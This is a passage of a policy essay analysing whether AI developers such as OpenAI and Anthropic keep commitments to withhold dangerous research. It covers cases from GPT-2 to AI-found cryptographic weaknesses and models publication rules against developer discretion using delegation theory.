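It helps to ask who benefits when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors takes effect only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Since companies know little about each other's safeguards, doubt keeps OpenAI bound and leaves Anthropic free. In the table, a firm had reason to withhold if its rival was merely more likely than not to do so, and Anthropic asks for a good deal more certainty than that. (The stakes are different, of course, and a company might reasonably want better odds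 before it delays its main product.)

As written, OpenAI's clause therefore looks more like a real condition, though the company itself decides whether it has been met. Anthropic's appendix sets a real condition for a developer with a clear lead, but comes close to releasing a developer in a tight race from the commitment. Both readings are consistent with good faith. Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would do no good, in which case the original promise was a poor one.

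How far to trust a promise to restrict publication depends more on the number of rivals than on the promise's wording. If any one careless developer can trigger the escape clause, the promise becomes weaker each time a new company reaches the frontier.

### From pausing to publishing

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these clauses to cover developing and deploying models, not publishing research papers. The reasoning behind them only partly applies to publication.

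Anthropic's main argument, that a developer may fall behind careless competitors if it pauses, hardly applies to publication. A developer does not fall behind by keeping its training methods secret, so careless competitors give it no reason to publish them. Anthropic plans to redact sensitive details about its training methods even from its risk reports.

The argument that one more contribution adds little harm is stronger for publishing research than for selling access to a model. Once a rival has put a dangerous method online, everyone has it permanently, and a second paper with the same contents adds very little. A rival that only sells access to a dangerous model can still add safeguards or withdraw it, so a second careless product may do more harm than it first appears.

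A company that loosens the filters on a paid service because a rival has none can tighten them again when the rival improves, but it can't take back weights it published for the same reason. An escape clause for open weights should therefore be much harder to invoke than one for a paid product, and neither company has written such a clause.

Conditional promises also require some openness. Anthropic can promise to match careful competitors only if those competitors show that they are careful, and its appendix refers to "legible demonstrations" of safety. But in the race model, knowing how capable everyone is can make a race more dangerous. Developers would need to publish convincing evidence about their safeguards without revealing how far ahead they are. This is difficult because a safeguard can usually be judged only against what the AI model can do.

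### What happened after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. According to Qi, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had kept o1's weights and training methods secret, so R1's release was a fair test of whether competition from an open rival leads closed developers to become more open again.

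DeepSeek's success was part of the reason OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, though OpenAI kept back its best model and methods. The table predicts more openness than this, because OpenAI should have lost most of its reason to hide its methods once DeepSeek had published a way to train such a model. Presumably OpenAI thought its methods were still better, or at least different enough to be worth hiding, in which case the two firms never had the same secret.

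Other developers became less open in the same year. DeepMind tightened its limits on papers, and Meta became less committed to open models. Both companies had their own reasons, so DeepSeek may not have caused these changes, but it clearly didn't make either company much more open.

DeepSeek's example may have had more influence on the timing of releases and on safety rules. Qi argues that when a trailing firm gives its model away, the leader hurries to sell its own while it still can. The motive is plausible, but the paper's errors make it poor support for that claim. OpenAI added the clause about careless rivals to its framework three months after DeepSeek released R1. The framework mentions a growing number of laboratories and "continual frontier AI proliferation", but it doesn't name DeepSeek, and the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

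Closed developers still face pressure to publish, since Moonshot has followed DeepSeek with strong open models and Nvidia is paying to build one. So far this pressure has led OpenAI to release models that it could give away without losing much. Promises to restrict publication would face a harder test if an open rival released a model that was both dangerous and as good as the best closed ones. Closed developers would then lose little by publishing something similar, and could argue with some justification that the harm was already done.

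## What developers did when a reason to withhold arrived

OpenAI first cited its Charter as a reason to withhold work in February 2019, ten months after publishing it. The company had announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI quoted the Charter's forecast that it would publish less and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case.

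OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, less than nine months after the announcement. It wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" up to that point.

Other people had meanwhile rebuilt the model. Connor Leahy, a student, announced in June that he would release his version, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. He explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that a release would make it harder for researchers to be cautious when it mattered. In August, about two months after Leahy held back, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which took about $50,000 of computing. They argued that plenty of others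 could do the same, and that people needed such models to build defences against machine-written text.

OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, so secrecy didn't help it sell anything. Withholding did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The episode is still decent evidence that OpenAI would withhold something it believed to be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so if it had to sacrifice a lot, because it lost only some goodwill among researchers for a few months.

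Seven years later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman uses the episode to illustrate the principle under which OpenAI reserves the right to change course.

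OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 could have been reasonable in February 2019 even though nothing bad happened. The company didn't know what people would do with the model, and waiting nine months to find out had little downside. But a company that remembers its first warning as a false alarm may want stronger evidence before it issues another.

Iterative deployment also changed what OpenAI withheld. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages for safety reasons, and eventually anyone could download the weights. The following year, it sold access to GPT-3 but never released the weights, making the once temporary restriction permanent in a way that suited its business.

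### Models for selected users

By 2026 developers were also keeping some finished models from most customers. On 30 September Google announced that, for now, it would release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic divided its users differently, giving defenders a tool that it doesn't want attackers to have. On 9 November it released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

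Restricting access to a model differs from withholding research. A hospital that uses Mythos learns what the model can do but not how Anthropic trained it, and Anthropic can revoke the hospital's access at any time. The training methods would have stayed secret even if the company had sold Mythos to everyone. So these decisions don't show whether a company would keep a promise to stop publishing methods, although they may show whether it will give up money for safety.

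They are of some use on that narrower question, because a company that withholds a finished model from willing customers loses sales. Anthropic probably lost little, because most customers could buy Fable instead. Google may have lost more with Argon, but a limited release can also save scarce computing power or build demand, so the net loss is hard to measure from outside.

The restrictions may not last long enough to matter much. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expects the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 to be broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. CyberScoop notes that the agencies cited no secret sources for this forecast. The forecast is roughly what one would expect if open models trail the leading models by a few months.

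The safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, but they give researchers much less guidance on what to do with a dangerous result that hasn't been built into a model.

### A refutation and a redacted report

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions on true-or-false variables and the solver has to find settings that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. It holds that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

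OpenAI and Anthropic both published their results. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI released its result on 26 October with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

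There was a possible reason to withhold the work, because one can write the task of breaking a cipher as a 3-SAT puzzle. But an improvement of this kind can be enormous in theory and useless to an attacker. Suppose that a cipher with a 128-bit key becomes a puzzle with 10,000 variables, and that the new method takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps. That comes to about 2^750 steps, whereas trying every key takes only 2^128. (These figures are illustrative and don't describe either company's algorithm.)

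Publishing also did the companies little commercial harm. Readers can't learn from a proof how to build the model that found it, so each company could advertise its model without giving away its lead. A safety-minded developer and a profit-minded one would both have published, so the decision doesn't help distinguish them.

The next month Anthropic withheld evidence that was closer to its commercial secrets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined internal data from Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed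 up other developers. METR disclosed the removal in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Three weeks before the report came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto METR's reports but could require "narrow redactions". The redactions covered much of what a reader would need to check the report's conclusion, though they may well have been narrow in page count.

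Anthropic's reason for the redactions fits both safety and commercial motives. If faster AI research is dangerous, then explaining how to speed it up is dangerous too, and it would also help Anthropic's competitors. As with GPT-4's training methods, outsiders can't separate the two motives. But METR, a named outside organisation, saw the evidence and could publish its own conclusion and disclose that Anthropic had removed things. The public got METR's estimate, but other researchers had to take most of the basis for it on trust, and Anthropic kept its advantage. Neither Anthropic nor METR gave a public date for restoring the missing evidence.

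### The weaknesses in cryptography

The hardest decision came at the end of 2026, when the thing to withhold was a danger to almost everybody who uses the internet.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, told the owners of classified networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers. It was partly responding to new disclosures from American AI companies about discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA announced the disclosures in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in which the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

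Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice the same day. The NSA's warning surprised the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

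Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so a software update couldn't simply repair them, but they didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

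They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Withholding the dates is a little surprising, since Anthropic had given the day its model found the 3-SAT algorithm. Dates might help a rival judge how quickly the models are improving, and would also show how long the companies and the government had known about the weaknesses.

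Finally, both companies were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Secrecy required these safeguards, because a company gains little by withholding a proof if a customer can ask its model to find it again. For the same reason, publishing a model's weights amounts to publishing, with some delay, whatever the model can discover.

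### Who decided to stop

The companies' earlier statements were vague. In April, in the statement of principles that discussed GPT-2, Altman had written that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That describes December quite well, but, like the Charter's forecast, it did not specify which problems would count or who would decide.

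The decision to pause AI-powered cryptography research apparently came largely from the NSA. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this work at the agency's request. According to one of them, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google had almost stopped its work in November. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the report and adds that the agency was considering stricter rules, including one that would give it a first look at significant findings. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI.

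By then, several news organisations had each reported different details of the pauses. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) compiles their accounts, including an Axios report that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. In their statement, the companies confirmed the findings and the consultation but neither confirmed a pause nor mentioned a request for one.

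Stopping research sets a developer back more than withholding a result does. One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. AI researchers and cryptographers complained about the pause. In their statement, the companies themselves cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

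Altman was more accommodating on a podcast that weekend. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had been right to claim the decision about "who sees what when".

This was roughly the situation in the two-firm table in the previous section, and both companies kept the secret. They had reported to the same agency and issued a joint statement, so each had good reason to expect the other to stay silent. The government's involvement presumably also discouraged disclosure. The case supports the idea that companies can hold back together when somebody coordinates them, but it gives much less reason to trust a promise that a company makes alone.

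### What Anthropic published the same week

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published other research on breaking codes, this time on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic showed its results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers before releasing them for anyone to examine. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The outside cryptographers agreed that nothing in use was in danger.

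Anthropic had two sets of results in the same field at about the same time. It published the set that threatened little and withheld the one that threatened systems in use. This comparison is more informative than the decision to withhold alone. Commercial value can't easily explain the difference, because Anthropic doesn't sell attacks on encryption and either paper would have made its model look impressive.

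The government's wishes could explain it, though. Officials had seen both sets of results and apparently wanted only one kept secret. A company that cared mainly about profit would also have been reluctant to publish an attack on encryption that protects its own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the affected cryptography and were rushing to replace it by mid-2027. In the earlier model's terms, h was large because much of the harm would have fallen on the developer.

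If a safety-minded company would have withheld the findings 99 times in 100 and a profit-minded one 90 times in 100, seeing the company withhold them should raise an outsider's confidence that it is safety-minded from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent.

### What outsiders could work out

The government had to tell people to replace their encryption without telling them what was wrong with it. This didn't go smoothly.

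The NSA's guidance listed algorithms that operators should look for and remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the list included the popular 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, the other main method of protecting web traffic. He inferred that somebody had found a new attack on those curves that needed no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, reached a similar view and then heard from what he called a reliable source that one of the curves, P-256, "was broken". Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, warns that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

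On an elliptic curve, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is calculated by adding a point on the curve to itself that many times. This calculation is quick, but reversing it is slow. The best published method of recovering the secret number for P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. A method that took 2^100 steps would be more than 250 million times faster, and any cryptographer would call the curve broken. Yet a million computers, each performing a trillion steps a second, would still need about 40,000 years. Nobody outside the small group with access knows the real figure, but a gap like this between a broken curve and a practical attack would explain how the agencies could be urgent and reassuring on the same day.

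Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves had problems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Prince confirmed the briefing but withheld the details. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price.

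*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) blames the secrecy for much of this. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. The academics who knew more kept quiet because, as Soghoian understands it, they had sworn secrecy and would lose access if they talked. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that takes down important systems, without the years of planning that preceded Y2K.

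Vagueness seems to have neither concealed where the weakness was nor helped companies fix it. Experts worked out where to look within about a day, and foreign intelligence services presumably did too, but an ordinary company could only guess which system to fix first. Naming the affected algorithms while withholding the method would have helped such companies and told the experts and intelligence services little they hadn't already inferred, although officials may have had reasons they could not give.

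The NSA also has its own interests, since an agency that breaks codes can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. In this case the NSA told people to abandon the affected methods, which suggests that it didn't mainly want to exploit them. But the next discovery might be more useful to it, and a developer that leaves the decision to the government relies on the government's motives as well as its own.

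### Publish the method or wait

Schneier wants the research published so that independent experts can analyse it. He expects other researchers to reproduce the results soon using AI models without such restrictions, and thinks some may already have. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, agrees that others could probably reproduce the results but thinks temporary secrecy still gives defenders more time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026) relays both views from The Wall Street Journal.

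Neither side expects the secret to last, but they disagree about whether keeping it for a few months is worthwhile. Schneier expects OpenAI's halt on cryptography research to gain a few months before open models catch up. The two companies' experience supports this, since their teams found the same thing separately and others will probably find it soon.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 systems use the weak encryption. Their owners replace 5 a month while the method is secret and 10 a month once it is public. One system-month of harm is one system that an attacker can break for one month.

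If the companies publish immediately, attackers can break all 100 systems on the first day, and the last one is safe after ten months, for a total of 500 system-months of exposure. If the method stays secret for four months and then comes out, only 80 systems are still vulnerable by then, and the total is 320. Even a short delay helps, although everyone knows it will end.

But if an attacker already has the method, the systems are also exposed during the four months of secrecy, which adds 360 and brings the total to 680. On these numbers, secrecy is better only if the chance that an attacker already has the method is below 50 per cent. This threshold equals the slow pace of replacement divided by the fast one, however long the secret lasts. If publication made owners work five times as fast instead of twice as fast, a 20 per cent chance would be enough to justify publishing.

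So Schneier's suspicion that somebody may already have the result matters more than his prediction that somebody soon will. Sullivan's case is stronger if the government's warning has already made people hurry, because publishing the details would then speed them up less. In early December both conditions seemed to favour a delay, because the attack was new, two of the most advanced laboratories in the world had needed unreleased models to find it, and the warning had gone out. The case for disclosure will become stronger as other models improve.

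The calculation leaves out considerations on each side. The agencies saw no immediate threat, so the attack may be impractical. If so, publishing it would do less harm and would let experts confirm that it doesn't work in practice. But delay can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, because new encryption only protects messages sent after it is adopted. The NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later.

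Schneier also points out that the post-quantum methods are relatively new and less studied, so AI might find weaknesses in them too. If American companies have stopped their cryptography research, they have stopped testing the replacements just as everyone is being urged to install them. This seems to me a better argument against the pause than against keeping the existing findings secret.

Most of the world will not have finished replacing its encryption by the time the secret gets out. An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Those deadlines will presumably move earlier, but not as early as next spring.

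### How much these decisions can show

The cryptography findings were about as easy to withhold as a dangerous result can be. The victims were obvious and included the companies themselves. A small group could keep the specific piece of mathematics secret, a government agency wanted it kept secret, and each company gave up one famous paper by withholding it.

Withholding general methods is a different decision, because an improvement in training makes every later model a bit more capable, for good purposes and bad, and nobody can identify whom a particular paper will hurt. A developer that stops publishing these methods also loses recruits and credit every year. The leading companies already keep most of them secret for commercial reasons, so their secrecy doesn't show what they would have done for safety alone.

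None of the decisions to withhold research followed a public rule that specified the trigger in advance. OpenAI cited its Charter when it withheld GPT-2, but the Charter had only forecast that OpenAI would publish less. In December, the companies and the government worked out the terms between themselves after the discovery. They may have chosen well, but an outsider trying in January 2026 to predict the decision would have had only a general sense of the companies' character and interests to go on.

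OpenAI and Anthropic's December statement gave no date or condition for publishing their methods, which is just as awkward. With GPT-2, OpenAI at least said when it would revisit the decision. If the weak encryption falls out of use, the reason for secrecy will be gone, and whether the companies then publish will be informative.

| Case | What the developer had said | What it withheld, and from whom | How long | Who gained |
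|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The Charter forecast less publishing | Full weights, data and training code, from the public | Under nine months for the weights | OpenAI got publicity, and researchers got time to study misuse |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google's framework tied safeguards to capabilities | Access to the model, from most users | "For now", with no fixed term | The selected users, and the public if the danger was real |
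| 3-SAT algorithms, October 2026 | No specific rule | Nothing in the proofs | Not applicable | Both companies gained prestige, and mathematicians got the result |
| METR's evidence, November 2026 | Anthropic could require "narrow redactions" | Most of the most informative evidence, from everyone but METR | No public end date | Anthropic kept its lead |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic's policy tied safeguards to capabilities | The less restricted version, from users without approval | No public end date | Approved defenders and biomedical researchers |
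| Lattice research, November 2026 | No specific rule | Nothing permanently, after advance review by cryptographers and the government | Until the review was over | Anthropic gained prestige, and cryptographers could test the work |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | OpenAI expected to work with governments on serious problems | Methods and discovery dates, from nearly everyone outside the companies and government | No public end date | Defenders gained time, and the NSA gained influence over the research |

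## Fixed rules and room for judgement

A developer that binds itself in advance has to choose the trigger before anyone knows which results will be dangerous. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed the references to cyber operations without explaining why, as GovAI noted. Ten months later, it was keeping secret the weaknesses it had found in encryption. The policy governs models, not papers, so it wouldn't have settled what to do with those findings. But its drafters knew as much about AI risk as almost anyone, and they still seem to have guessed wrong about where the danger would arise.

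A rule can also cover too much. If OpenAI had promised in 2019 never to publish the weights of a language model that could write a passable news story, it could not have released the full GPT-2, or gpt-oss six years later. Altman now calls the worry behind such a promise misplaced.

This problem did not arise in the earlier model of commitment, because everyone knew in advance which publication would do harm. The developer therefore lost nothing useful by giving up the option to publish it.

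### What a rule costs and what freedom costs

In what economists call a delegation problem, a principal decides how much freedom to leave to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. In the version analysed in *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks the one it prefers. When a developer promises to restrict publication later, the principal is the developer at the time of the promise, along with the people who rely on it, and the agent is the same company's management some years later.

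In a simple model, capability lies on a scale with a best point at which to stop publishing. A developer withholds useful research if it stops earlier and publishes dangerous work if it stops later. The loss is the square of the distance between the best point and the actual stopping point, so a miss of 4 is four times as bad as a miss of 2. When the developer makes its promise, nobody knows the best point, only its average and its variance, s².

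A fixed rule sets the trigger at the average best point for stopping publication. Its expected loss is the average squared distance between the trigger and the true best point, which is the variance, s². A developer that is free to choose will see the true best point when it arrives, but it gains from publishing, so it always stops too late by some amount b and loses b². Discretion is therefore better when b is smaller than s.

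Suppose s is 3, so the loss under the rule is 9. A developer with b = 2 loses only 4 if left free to decide, so the rule would make things worse. A developer with b = 4 loses 16, so the rule is better, even though it reflects nothing people have learned since they wrote it.

If a firm stops publishing too early, b is negative, but squaring removes the sign. A company that stops 4 points early to protect its sales therefore also loses 16. Judging by GPT-4 and Gemini, stopping too early may be the more common mistake with training methods, and a rule that only forbids late publication doesn't prevent it.

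The principal can also leave the developer free to stop whenever it likes up to some latest point. Suppose that every best point within a range is equally likely. With s at 3, the range is about 10.4 wide. The best ceiling lies b below the top of the range, and the loss is then

b² − 4b³/(3R)

where R is the width of the range and b is no more than half of it. That comes to 3.0 when b is 2 and 7.8 when b is 4, so the ceiling beats both the fixed rule and complete freedom. A firm that tends to close early would need an earliest point instead. OpenAI's old pledge not to keep information private for private benefit was a crude limit of that kind.

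An outside body could instead make the decision after asking the developer what it knows, but this works less well than one might hope. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, use the example of a regional manager who understands local conditions but wants a bigger operation than headquarters does. Headquarters discounts what the manager reports, so the manager can credibly convey only rough categories, and fewer of them as the two sides' interests diverge. The advice becomes worthless once the manager's bias exceeds a quarter of the range of possible local conditions.

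Here a quarter of the range is 2.6. A developer with b = 2 can tell the outside body only "early" or "late", roughly, and the loss is 6.25, which is worse than letting the developer decide. The outside body learns nothing from a developer with b = 4.

| | Developer stops 2 too late | Developer stops 4 too late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at the average | 9 | 9 |
| Complete freedom | 4 | 16 |
| Outside body decides on the developer's advice | 6.25 | 9 |
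| Freedom up to the best ceiling | 3.0 | 7.8 |

An outside body is much more useful if it can examine the evidence itself, as METR did at Anthropic. In Jain and Roy's example, the manager's word is least credible when demand looks strong, because that is when the manager most wants to expand. Likewise, a developer's assurance that a result is safe to publish would be least credible when the developer had the most to gain from publishing.

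These figures assume that people can put odds on where the danger lies. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop that assumption and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. They find that a principal who must choose one fixed set of options should leave the agent completely free when b is less than half the range, and otherwise fix the decision at the midpoint. Half the range is 5.2 here, so even the developer with b = 4 should be free, because a fixed rule might miss by as much as 5.2. Someone who expects AI to produce nasty surprises therefore has a reason to prefer discretion, provided they have some idea of how biased the developer is.

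### Exceptions that cost something

A developer can also adopt a rule that it can break only by accepting a penalty. The economist Susanne Lohmann described such an arrangement for central banks in 1992. A government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low, but such a banker responds too rigidly to severe economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. Dismissal is worth the penalty only in extreme cases, and the banker gives way in those cases because he or she can foresee being dismissed.

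Suppose the best stopping point for publication is 1 below the average nine times in ten, and 9 above it one time in ten, when the research proves far less dangerous than people feared. The variance is still 9. For a developer with b = 4, the loss is still 9 under a fixed rule set at the average and 16 under complete freedom, and the best ceiling does no better than the fixed rule.

Now suppose the rule is set at the usual best point, 1 below the average, and the developer can leave it by accepting a penalty. Suppose the developer's loss is also squared distance, but measured from the point it prefers. Leaving the rule then reduces its loss by 16 in the usual case, where it wants to stop 4 points later, and by 196 in the rare case, where it wants to stop 14 later. With any penalty between 16 and 196, the developer keeps to the rule in the usual case, nine times in ten, and leaves it in the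 rare one. The public's loss is 0 in the usual case and 16 in the rare one, an average of 1.6. The gain is so large because the example has a rare extreme. If every point in the range is equally likely, the best arrangement of this type reduces the loss only to 7.8, the same as the ceiling.

For an AI developer, this would mean withholding by default once the trigger is reached. To publish anything the rule covers, the developer would need an outside body's consent and a public reason. Getting consent takes time, and a bad reason can embarrass the developer for years. Lohmann, in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that well-designed institutions can make a commitment both credible and flexible, and explains this through audience costs, the harm decision-makers suffer when people see them break their word. When the reason is public, the audience can judge whether it fits the particular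 result or would excuse publishing almost anything.

He and colleagues find that the principal can do better than either complete freedom or a fixed decision by offering a default, ruling out everything just above it, and allowing some freedom beyond that gap. A biased agent would take a small exception every time, so the principal offers only large ones, which the agent wants only when circumstances call for them. When b is half the range, this cuts the worst-case loss by about a third. Their best rule also randomly varies how much freedom lies beyond the gap, which is hard to imagine in a company's publication policy. But the problem with small exceptions still applies, because a developer that could always publish "just the outline" of a dangerous method would do so often.

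Exceptions can also weaken a rule because people expect them. This has happened with currency pegs. If traders expect a devaluation, they sell the currency, the peg becomes expensive to defend, and the government devalues. Similarly, rivals who expect a developer to get an exception may prepare to publish their own version of the work, which gives the developer a reason to ask for the exception.

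### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, described another kind of rule, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay if those safeguards are missing.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The notes suggest a fairly exact threshold, such as giving a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a better than 10 per cent chance of success. Once a model crosses it, the developer must keep users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the weights. Karnofsky also considered a version of the rule that would forbid releasing the weights of such a model, but left open whether the danger would justify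 losing the benefits of an open model.

An if-then rule ties the stopping point to a measurement, so its drafters don't have to predict when danger will arrive. The remaining uncertainty comes from measurement errors and the possibility that the drafters chose the wrong thing to measure. If using a measurement reduced s from 3 to 1, the rule would lose only 1 and would do better than discretion for any developer that stops more than 1 point too late. People who disagree about timing can also accept the same rule, because those who think the capability will never arrive expect to give up very little.

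Anthropic's experience suggests that the measurement error is large. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The rule still changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards as a precaution, although nobody could say for certain that a model had crossed the threshold, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters.

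The developer's bias also affects how it judges whether a model has reached a threshold. GovAI explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Even Oliver Habryka, who thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking its promise, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

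Karnofsky warned in his primer that today's commitments might look ill-conceived in another year or two, and that such commitments suit a few distinct catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many smaller incidents. The second point is a serious limitation for research papers. If publishing training methods does harm, it probably does so gradually, by making everyone's next model a little more capable, so no single paper would cross a threshold.

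### OpenAI's adaptability principle

OpenAI has moved towards discretion. The last of the five principles that Altman published in April 2026 is "adaptability". Under this principle, OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns, and the company promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

The best argument for this is that s is very large. A company that had written detailed publication rules in 2018 would have written them for systems nothing like today's. Altman's one example of a possible change is also towards more caution, as he says OpenAI might have to trade some of its users' "empowerment" for more resilience. Any developer that plans to restrict publication later needs the freedom to become more cautious. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) for limits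 on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so adaptability has not so far meant only loosening restrictions.

*Their principles*, a 2026 newsletter essay, treats the same example as a sign of which principle OpenAI will abandon next. It contrasts the Charter's "we commit" with the new document's "we believe" and "we envision". The contrast is a little unfair, because the new document also uses "we will" often, and the Charter never used a stronger verb than "expect" about publishing less.

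The critics have stronger evidence in what OpenAI's new principles omit. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that they do not mention the promise to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first. Altman's post doesn't explain the omission. If the principles replace the Charter on this point, OpenAI fell short of its promise of transparency in the same document where it made that promise. Transparency is a weak restraint even when a company practises it, because adaptability is, in Lohmann's terms, an escape clause that the company can invoke just by publishing a blog post.

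Altman's argument is about s and the critics' is about b, so both can be right. The choice between a rule and discretion depends on which is larger when the decision comes. As dangerous capabilities get closer, s probably falls because people find out what those capabilities look like, while the bias b probably grows because more money is at stake. Discretion therefore suits the early years better than the late ones. But a developer that waited to adopt a rule would have more reason to refuse one by then. It might do better to commit early to a procedure, for example by agreeing now that an outside body will set the trigger in two years and revise it every year after that.

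### Which mistake is worse

Stopping publication too late is harder to correct than stopping too early, because a developer can publish withheld work later but cannot recall what it has published. The calculation so far has treated the two errors as equally bad.

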